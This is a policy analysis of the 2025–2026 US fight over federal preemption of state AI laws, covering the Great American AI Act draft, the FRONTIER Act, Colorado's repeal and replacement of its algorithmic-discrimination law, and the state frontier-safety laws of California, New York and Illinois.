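Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a federal frontier standard is worth 5 points to the safety camp and 1 point to the ethics camp, which gains a little from extra disclosure. A broad freeze on state AI laws takes 3 points from the safety camp and 4 from the ethics camp. A narrow freeze, which blocks only state frontier-safety laws, takes 2 points from the safety camp and none from the ethics camp.

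| Outcome | Safety camp | Ethics camp |
|---|---|---|
| Congress does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Broad freeze, no federal standard | −3 | −4 |
| Federal standard and broad freeze | 5 − 3 = +2 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Federal standard and narrow freeze | 5 − 2 = +3 | 1 − 0 = +1 |

Both camps oppose a freeze on state AI laws that comes with no federal standard, as they did in 2025. If Congress adds the standard, the safety camp comes out 2 points ahead and the ethics camp 3 points behind, so the safety camp would accept the bill if it considered nothing else. It might still refuse if it expected to need the ethics camp's help in a later fight and valued that help at more than 2 points.

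The standard's value to the safety camp also depends on whether the camp trusts the government to enforce it. If the camp puts the probability of proper enforcement at p, the standard is worth 5p to it. The broad trade then beats doing nothing only if 5p is more than 3, so p must exceed 60%. For the narrow trade, the threshold is 40%. Distrust of the administration can therefore keep the two camps together, and a narrower freeze can make a deal attractive to both.

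### The proposals of 2026

In 2026 the White House sent Congress the legislative recommendations that Trump had asked for the previous December. It also discouraged state AI laws by pressuring Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Senate vote against the moratorium, wrote the first legislative text for a federal framework. According to MultiState, the text covered consumer safety, children, online platform liability and intellectual property. Her office's contents list also includes the NO FAKES Act, on imitations of people's voices and likenesses, and protection for electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, notes that Blackburn called for one national standard.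 She had rejected preemption in 2025 when it threatened Tennessee's performers, and now proposed it together with federal protection for them. This was an early sign that the right trade could win over members of the 2025 coalition.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the most serious offer to the safety camp. On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released for comment before formal introduction. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan, who had favoured stricter oversight, agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

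The draft applied mainly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents, and hire private auditors licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The auditors would judge whether a company had followed its plan and whether its precautions were adequate. CAISI would get up to $100 million a year, many times its existing budget. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

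The draft offered the ethics camp much less. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists better labour statistics, a study of aid for displaced workers, and a requirement that employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. It lists no rule on algorithmic discrimination or workplace surveillance. It also includes a study of government pressure on AI companies over content moderation, an issue accelerationists and conservatives had pressed for years.

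Even the audits offered to the safety camp would have covered less time than it seemed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) gave companies up to a year to hire an auditor and ended the audit requirement three years after enactment. Companies might therefore have faced audits for only about two of the three years of preemption.

### Which state laws would have fallen?

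The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment", including choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have regulated the "implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of AI systems and enforced laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary civil rights and labour laws.

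Hiring software shows why that division worried people. A state could have forbidden employers to use a program that unfairly rejects older applicants, but it probably could not have required the developer to test for that bias before releasing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) grants that the line between development and deployment has "some intuitive appeal", but argues that it fails because the developer controls the training data and is the one who can fix a biased model. An employer who buys the software often can't inspect it.

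The sponsors distinguished between federalizing state laws and preempting them. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated media. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself made no such distinction.

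In practice, the draft favoured the safety camp. It would have replaced the state frontier laws with federal rules that were in some ways stronger. But it had no equivalent to the state duty to summarise training data, and it replaced compulsory watermarks with voluntary standards. The ethics camp had long demanded disclosure of training data, and both camps had supported watermarks in 2023.

The clause's scope was uncertain. Bullock found no existing preemption law that used the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have had no firm precedent to follow. Some commentators thought only the three frontier laws and similar ones were at risk, but Bullock thought a court was unlikely to read the clause so narrowly.

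### Who opposed the draft?

Consumer groups and unions rejected the draft bill at once. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, the group's J.B. Branch called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave it a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies' power, said it traded away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". That was an exaggeration, since the draft kept general civil rights laws and offered audits that no federal law required. But the audits were for catastrophic risk, and would mostly benefit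 different people from those who would lose state rules on biased or unsafe products.

The safety groups that spoke out on the day of the launch opposed the draft's preemption clause, like the ethics camp. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control and supported the licensed auditors, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He named child safety and consumer protection as areas where the states did more. Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake".

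ARI's reaction is the most informative because, given its position in 2025, it seemed the most likely to accept a deal. Yet it began an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, in the week the draft appeared. It then collected thousands of petitions from voters there with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and others. It also held a press conference with union leaders, civil rights advocates and child-safety campaigners, which MacKenzie describes in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. ARI, the organisation closest to the safety camp, was making the ethics camp's case and doing much of the organising.

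The letter in MacKenzie's title came from state lawmakers of both parties in 42 states, led by the Massachusetts Democrat Michael Moore and the Ohio Republican Louis Blessing. They feared that the draft would override state laws on privacy, on discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and on models trained on child abuse material or copyrighted work. They also expected technology companies to use the preemption clause in court against laws that its sponsors had not meant to affect. They complained that the draft removed state protections without providing a federal framework to replace them, which was wrong about frontier safety but largely right about the laws they listed. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) found state leaders anxious that Congress would again try to take away their power to legislate.

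The industry liked preemption more than the audits. The Insurance Journal reported that technology firms praised the draft, and TechNet, an association of technology executives, later called it "a constructive starting point". NetChoice, another industry group, objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework two days before the draft appeared, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

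Three Democrats and three Republicans in Congress backed the draft, but neither sponsor appeared to have the support of party leaders. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter".

### Why would a safety advocate accept preemption?

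Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had helped discredit the Blackburn–Cruz compromise in 2025, made the fullest case for a trade. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its preemption clause was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. He would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws on audits, transparency and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects and leaves other state laws alone. He considered that "a very reasonable compromise" and predicted that most of the safety community would support it or stay neutral if the sponsors made the limits clear.

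His main reason is that only the federal government will have the staff, money and legal powers to respond if advanced AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years. Because building up that expertise takes years, he thinks the work should start before a crisis. An episode that month supported his argument. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock took no position on whether the decision was wise, but he objected that officials had improvised with powers designed for something else and had given the company no due process.

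He also argues that state laws are weaker than they look. Illinois requires audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Auditors may therefore compete for business by being lenient. Elon Musk's company xAI could satisfy California's law with a minimal safety plan that described its practices only in general terms. A federal agency with the power to license auditors and set minimum standards could address both problems.

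This argument is persuasive about frontier audits, though it depends on a government willing to use its new powers. Bullock acknowledges that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who would have been in charge, had shown little sympathy for safety concerns. He thinks a weakly enforced law would still be worth having, because a later crisis could change officials' minds. Even so, he wanted changes to the federal half of the draft. It left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, and it protected whistleblowers only when they reported a breach of federal law, even though legal AI development could be dangerous.

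### The narrower bill

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and their four co-sponsors introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a much narrower preemption clause. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) blocks states from placing new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they handle it, and safety incident reporting. States can still regulate the use of AI through civil rights, consumer and privacy law, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and closely related laws.

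This came close to Bullock's one-to-one trade. In exchange for the federal rules, the safety camp would give up mostly state laws that it had wanted itself. A state could probably still make developers test hiring software for bias, because such a test is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The federal powers also grew. The bill would have let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The pause letter of 2023 had called on governments to be ready to impose a halt, and this bill would have let one official halt individual models. No one in the federal government, including the president, could have restricted a model on those grounds in any other way, which would have limited improvisation like that seen in June.

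Several safety groups responded more favorably to the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had helped gather petitions against the June draft, called the bill "meaningfully better". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on independent audits, thought it the strongest federal proposal to date but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Outside the safety camp, King argued in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, written for the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, that licensed auditors could adapt to new technology better than detailed standards written into law.

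Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the improvements but did not endorse the bill. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. The bill also dropped the June draft's three-year limit, so states would lose these powers permanently. He also feared that loose wording could preempt laws on AI's dangers to patients and consumers. The text partly supports this concern. Its section on incident reports covers a "material failure of a safety mitigation" without requiring that the failure threaten a catastrophe, so a developer could try to use it to challenge a state rule on reporting medical errors.

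Safety advocates also had doubts about the federal side. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, predicted that the new under secretary's office would be underpowered, with fewer resources than the June draft would have given CAISI. If that is right, the bill offered safety advocates broader federal powers that were less likely to be used well.

### Where did the groups divide?

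Groups in both the ethics and safety camps opposed the June draft, so it did not split one camp from the other. ARI and Encode campaigned alongside Public Citizen. Safety advocates may have acted partly out of self-interest, since they also distrusted the administration that would enforce the deal. But Steinhauser and ARI objected specifically to the loss of protections for children, consumers and workers, so they were at least willing to use their influence to defend laws outside their own cause.

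A split between insiders and grassroots campaigners fits the statements somewhat better. Lawyers and audit specialists tended to ask for changes to the text, while unions and anti-monopoly campaigners told Congress to drop the June draft. But ARI and Encode did both, mobilising Trahan's voters and then giving her detailed comments. The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause within seven weeks. There is no direct proof that the petitions caused the change, but opposition from so many potential supporters of frontier rules surely made the broad clause harder to defend.

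The clearest disagreement was over whether any concession could make preemption acceptable. Bullock named one that would. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) seemed open to a trade too, since a redraft could meet its objections to the July bill, and its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* set minimum conditions for a federal framework. The union presidents named no concession they would accept. The division between camps does matter here, because a federal frontier standard can make up for the safety camp's loss of a state frontier law, but not for a worker's loss of a state rule on biased software.

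Some signs of an ethics–safety divide did appear in July. The ten endorsements that Trahan's office collected came mainly from safety, auditing and technology policy organisations, and none came from a civil rights group or a union. This is weak evidence, because a politician's list of endorsements leaves out critics and people who had nothing to say. The consumer group Public Knowledge was also an exception soon afterwards, calling the bill "the best proposal (so far)" and asking for "real rules, not voluntary guardrails" at the frontier, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*.

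### The stalled bill

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still showed no further action in early September. Bullock had warned that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". By the end of September neither Trump nor the House speaker was backing it, and in December the leading companies' promised audits still depended only on the voluntary accord. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The two camps therefore have not had to face a final vote on a bill that gave one of them most of what it wanted, which would be their hardest choice.

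## How did state laws on algorithmic discrimination and on frontier safety fare, and why?

Congress never passed a general ban on state AI laws, so governors and state legislators decided how ethics and safety advocates fared. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier-safety laws, but Colorado, the first state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, had repealed it before it took effect.

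### An employer and an AI developer

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI systems that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about people's education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Anyone doing business in the state who used such a system was a "deployer" with duties under the act.

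A hypothetical delivery company in Denver has 300 employees and buys software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. Colorado's law would have required it to use reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination. HR Dive, a trade publication, listed the other requirements: a risk management programme, an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any modification, notices to applicants, and a public statement about the company's AI systems and the data they collect. A rejected applicant could have asked for reasons, corrected wrong data and, where technically feasible, appealed to a human. If the company discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

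The software's developer also owed reasonable care. Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the act presumed a developer had used reasonable care if it took specified steps, such as giving customers certain information, although the state could rebut that presumption. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of the paperwork. The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation, and Colorado's consumer law counts a separate violation for each person affected. Failing to notify 100 applicants could therefore have cost the delivery company up to $2 million in theory.

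California's frontier-safety law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, send the state summaries of its assessments of models it uses internally, and protect whistleblowers. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

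The Colorado act would probably have covered thousands of organisations, while the frontier laws cover only a handful. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026) lists the companies covered by New York's similar law as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and "a few others".

The two companies' duties also differ in kind. The delivery company would have been responsible for preventing discrimination by software that it did not write and might not be able to inspect. The AI developer knows its own model, writes its own safety plan, and breaks the law mainly by failing to publish or follow that plan.

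### Colorado's retreat

In his signing statement for the 2024 act, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, urged legislators to revise it and objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. Trump made a similar argument against disparate impact a year later. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, critics immediately objected to the act's breadth, its cost to local businesses and the uncertainty about how to comply.

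In May 2025 several leading Colorado Democrats, including Governor Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, asked the legislature to delay the act. An attempt to rewrite it failed that month. In a special session in August, legislators postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. A task force convened by Polis then worked on a replacement. It published its proposal on 17 March 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

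The new law removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and dropped impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the remaining duties. From January 2027, the delivery company must tell applicants that it uses ranking software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the software's role in plain language. The applicant can have factual errors corrected and ask for meaningful human review. The developer must describe the software's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations.

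Enforcement is gentler too. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation before suing. Applicants cannot sue under the new law, but if they sue under existing discrimination law, the new law sets rules for how courts divide fault between the developer and the employer.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) disputes that the state backed down, arguing that the new law focuses on what AI systems do to people instead of on the technology. The law's scope partly supports this, as it covers organisations of every size, including nonprofits, and software that only assists a decision (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Even so, DLA Piper's description seems more accurate for discrimination. A rejected applicant can now ask for a human reviewer, but nobody has to check for bias in advance, and one applicant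 cannot see a pattern that only shows up across hundreds of applications.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser on 9 April 2026, when the 2024 act was still due to take effect in June. xAI argued that the act violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026). This put Marc Andreessen's claim that alignment is a form of censorship into constitutional terms.

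On 24 April the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Trump's December 2025 order had called for such challenges. In its announcement, the Justice Department argued that the act denied people equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division, said that states could not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

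No court has ruled on these arguments. The complaint about the diversity exemption is more specific than the one about disparate impact, since the 2024 act allowed some differences in treatment because of their purpose. Challenging disparate impact is more ambitious, because federal employment law has recognised the doctrine for decades. Colorado's new law removed the duty that both xAI and the department had attacked, so they may need different arguments.

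The case could also delay enforcement of the new law. On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction, whether the rules implement the 2024 act or a replacement. Proskauer reports that the state may not enforce either law until 14 days after the court decides on that request. If Weiser adopted final rules on 15 December, for instance, xAI could wait until 12 January to file. By then the new law would have been in effect for almost two weeks, but the state still could not enforce it.

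Weiser's office published draft rules in August and a revised version in October. Business groups wanted more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay together asked for stronger rules.

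### Automated decisions in other states

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a bill similar to Colorado's act, in early 2025. The Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed it that March, arguing that it would drive away investment and that existing law already prohibited discrimination.

In Texas, the Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a broad bill with duties of care and impact assessments. The version that became law in June 2025, HB 149, bans developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under it, disparate impact alone does not prove intent. If the delivery company's software rejected far more women than men because it penalised gaps in employment, Texas would have to show that someone intended that result. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the company could have been liable for failing to take reasonable care to prevent it.

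California went further than Texas, mostly through regulators. Its Civil Rights Council issued rules, effective October 2025, confirming that the state's employment discrimination law, including its ban on disparate impact, covers automated tools. The rules apply to employers with five or more employees, who must keep the relevant records for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias can count for or against it in a lawsuit.

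California's privacy regulator wrote separate rules on automated decisions that take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, the rules cover only larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only systems that substantially replace human judgement. An employer can avoid them if someone who understands the software's output also considers other information and has the power to decide differently, but Colorado's law would still apply. Where California's rules apply, a business must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some hiring tools are exempt from that requirement if they work as intended and do not discriminate unlawfully.

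Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 with HB 3773, which took effect in January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell workers when they use it in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law on 2 June 2026, even though the federal government had already intervened against Colorado (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Since October, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated system, and have had to say in layoff notices whether AI was a cause.

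### From SB 1047 to three frontier laws

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol, undergo yearly independent audits, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. His reasoning was close to the ethics camp's case for regulating how AI is used, although he was also under heavy pressure from the industry.

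Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report stressed transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, followed that approach in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The new law, in force since January 2026, has no shutdown requirement, compulsory audits or general duty of reasonable care.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad duties "without adequate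 specificity".

She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they also replaced the training-cost threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, now closely follows SB 53. The amendments therefore removed much of what had led Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) to prefer the RAISE Act to SB 53.

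New York's final law is still somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules. Companies must also disclose who owns them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, follows the same model but also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This is the first such requirement in the country, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a safety group that helped shape the bill, identified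 its main limitation in Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Auditors check whether a company has followed its own plan, but a company could follow its plan perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

California returned to the subject that year with SB 813, which Mills reports lets the state certify independent organisations to verify companies' safety claims. In September Newsom also ordered agencies to recommend further measures. Mills expected these to include outside evaluation and reports on loss-of-control incidents.

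| State law or rules | Date | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated decisions and discrimination** | | | |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Signed May 2024 | Repealed before it took effect | Reasonable care against discrimination, impact assessments, notices, appeals |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Signed August 2024 | In force | No discriminatory effects from AI in employment; notice to workers |
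| Virginia HB 2094 | Vetoed March 2025 | Not law | Similar to Colorado's 2024 act |
| Texas HB 149 | Signed June 2025 | In force | No AI intended to discriminate unlawfully |
| California civil rights rules | In effect from October 2025 | In force | Existing employment discrimination law covers automated tools; records kept for four years |
| California privacy rules | Completed September 2025 | Automated-decision duties start January 2027 | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal |
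| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed May 2026 | Starts January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Notice, explanation, correction, human review |
| **Frontier safety** | | | |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Not law | Reasonable care, safety protocols, shutdown capability, audits |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
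| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Starts January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports and a new oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Starts January 2027, audits in 2028 | Similar to SB 53, with yearly independent audits |
| California SB 813 | Signed 2026 | Enacted | State certification of independent verifiers |
| **Both** | | | |
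| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Signed June 2026 | Partly in force | Layoff disclosures and no "the software did it" defence; also covers frontier models, chatbots and synthetic media |

### Why did the frontier laws do better?

One explanation is that a law on how AI is used draws opposition in every legislative district. Nearly all legislators have a hospital, a school and a bank in their district, but very few have a frontier AI company. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists representatives of hospitals, emergency doctors, school executives, technology firms and consumer-data companies among those who spoke about the replacement bill at a Senate hearing.

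However, the number of firms a law regulates can't be decisive. California's civil rights rules and Illinois's HB 3773 apply to far more firms than any frontier law does, and both survived. They mostly extend existing discrimination law to a new tool, so they add little paperwork for a careful employer. Covering only a few companies did not save SB 1047, because those companies were rich and well organised.

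Support from AI companies fits the outcomes of the frontier bills better. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel", although the company still preferred federal leadership. According to Dougherty, legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

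But the companies supported the bills partly because of what the bills contained. The leading developers had already published safety plans before SB 53, so the law mainly required them to continue and put pressure on rivals to do the same. Business support also extended beyond frontier laws. The Colorado Technology Association spoke for SB 26-189 once legislators removed the duty of care.

Partisan objections to discrimination law clearly affected federal action. The Justice Department went to court against Colorado's 2024 act and attacked it as "woke", while SB 53 remained in force. Only Democrats sponsored the Colorado act, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its replacement had several Republican sponsors and passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Further evidence comes from Texas, where Republican legislators accepted a law on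 discrimination by AI but kept disparate impact out of it.

The charge explains much less about why Colorado retreated. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the replacement partly to pressure from the Trump administration, and Goodwin mentions both federal preemption efforts and the EU's decision in May 2026 to delay its AI Act. The dates show that these were only part of the cause. The task force published its proposal more than three weeks before xAI sued and well before the EU's decision. Polis had objected to the act in 2024, when Biden was president. Threats from Washington may have made revision more urgent, but Democrats and businesses in Colorado had wanted it for two years.

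Discrimination laws also face opposition from Democrats. In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers, because he thought its notice requirements were too broad. Frontier bills can also fail in conservative states without anyone calling them woke. In early 2026 the White House opposed Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, and it did not pass.

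How strict the duties were explains more of the record than any of these factors. SB 1047 imposed a duty of care and failed, whereas SB 53 relied mostly on disclosure and passed. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases before the RAISE Act took effect. Colorado replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with notices, explanations and human review. Both groups of laws therefore moved from duties to prevent harm towards transparency. Frontier safety advocates lost in 2024 and returned with a lighter bill, while Colorado's supporters had already won a demanding law, which the state then dismantled.

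Illinois's frontier law requires audits as well as disclosure, despite industry objections. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. But only a few rich companies will have to pay for the audits. Colorado's impact assessments would have cost much less individually, but a vast number of organisations would have had to do them, many of which had never thought of themselves as AI businesses. Burdensome requirements seem easiest to pass when they apply to few companies and some of those companies agree to them.

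### What did each camp do for the other's bills?

The frontier bills had some support from outside the safety camp. SB 1047's official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also urged Newsom to sign it. Economic Security California Action and Encode then sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. So some of the ethics camp's natural allies worked for laws on catastrophic risk, although the camp's best-known researchers did not lead these campaigns. In New York, the industry focused its attack on the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, and later spent heavily against his campaign for Congress.

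There is less evidence that frontier-safety groups helped defend laws on algorithmic discrimination. None spoke at the Colorado Senate hearing on SB 26-189. This is weak evidence of indifference, because groups could also send written testimony and the bill went from introduction to signature in two weeks. But Colorado's 2024 act had been in trouble for two years, and national safety groups never made saving it a prominent cause, as they did with stopping federal preemption.

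The ethics camp could not agree on the replacement either. At the hearing, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition spoke in favour. Consumer Reports, a local of the Communications Workers of America, and Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, asked for amendments. Nobody opposed it outright. After two years of delays, strong rights seemed unlikely to take effect, and some civil rights advocates apparently preferred modest ones that might.

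The Illinois law may even have hurt the ethics camp. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state and preempts local rules. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. If courts read the Illinois clause broadly, Chicago could not pass a similar requirement, even though hiring software has little to do with catastrophic risk. Illinois workers would still have HB 3773, but that law does not require audits.

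## How did industry money and charitable funding shape the two camps?

Some AI companies supported the lighter state frontier laws, but several of the industry's richest investors and executives were paying to stop states from passing more of them. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network sought light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. These goals threatened both camps' work in the states. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the network's position would mostly match David Sacks's.

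### Money claimed and money filed

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's campaign finance tracker. One arm, Think Big, spends on Democratic races and another, American Mission, on Republican ones. A third, Building the Future, joined in October 2026 to help candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

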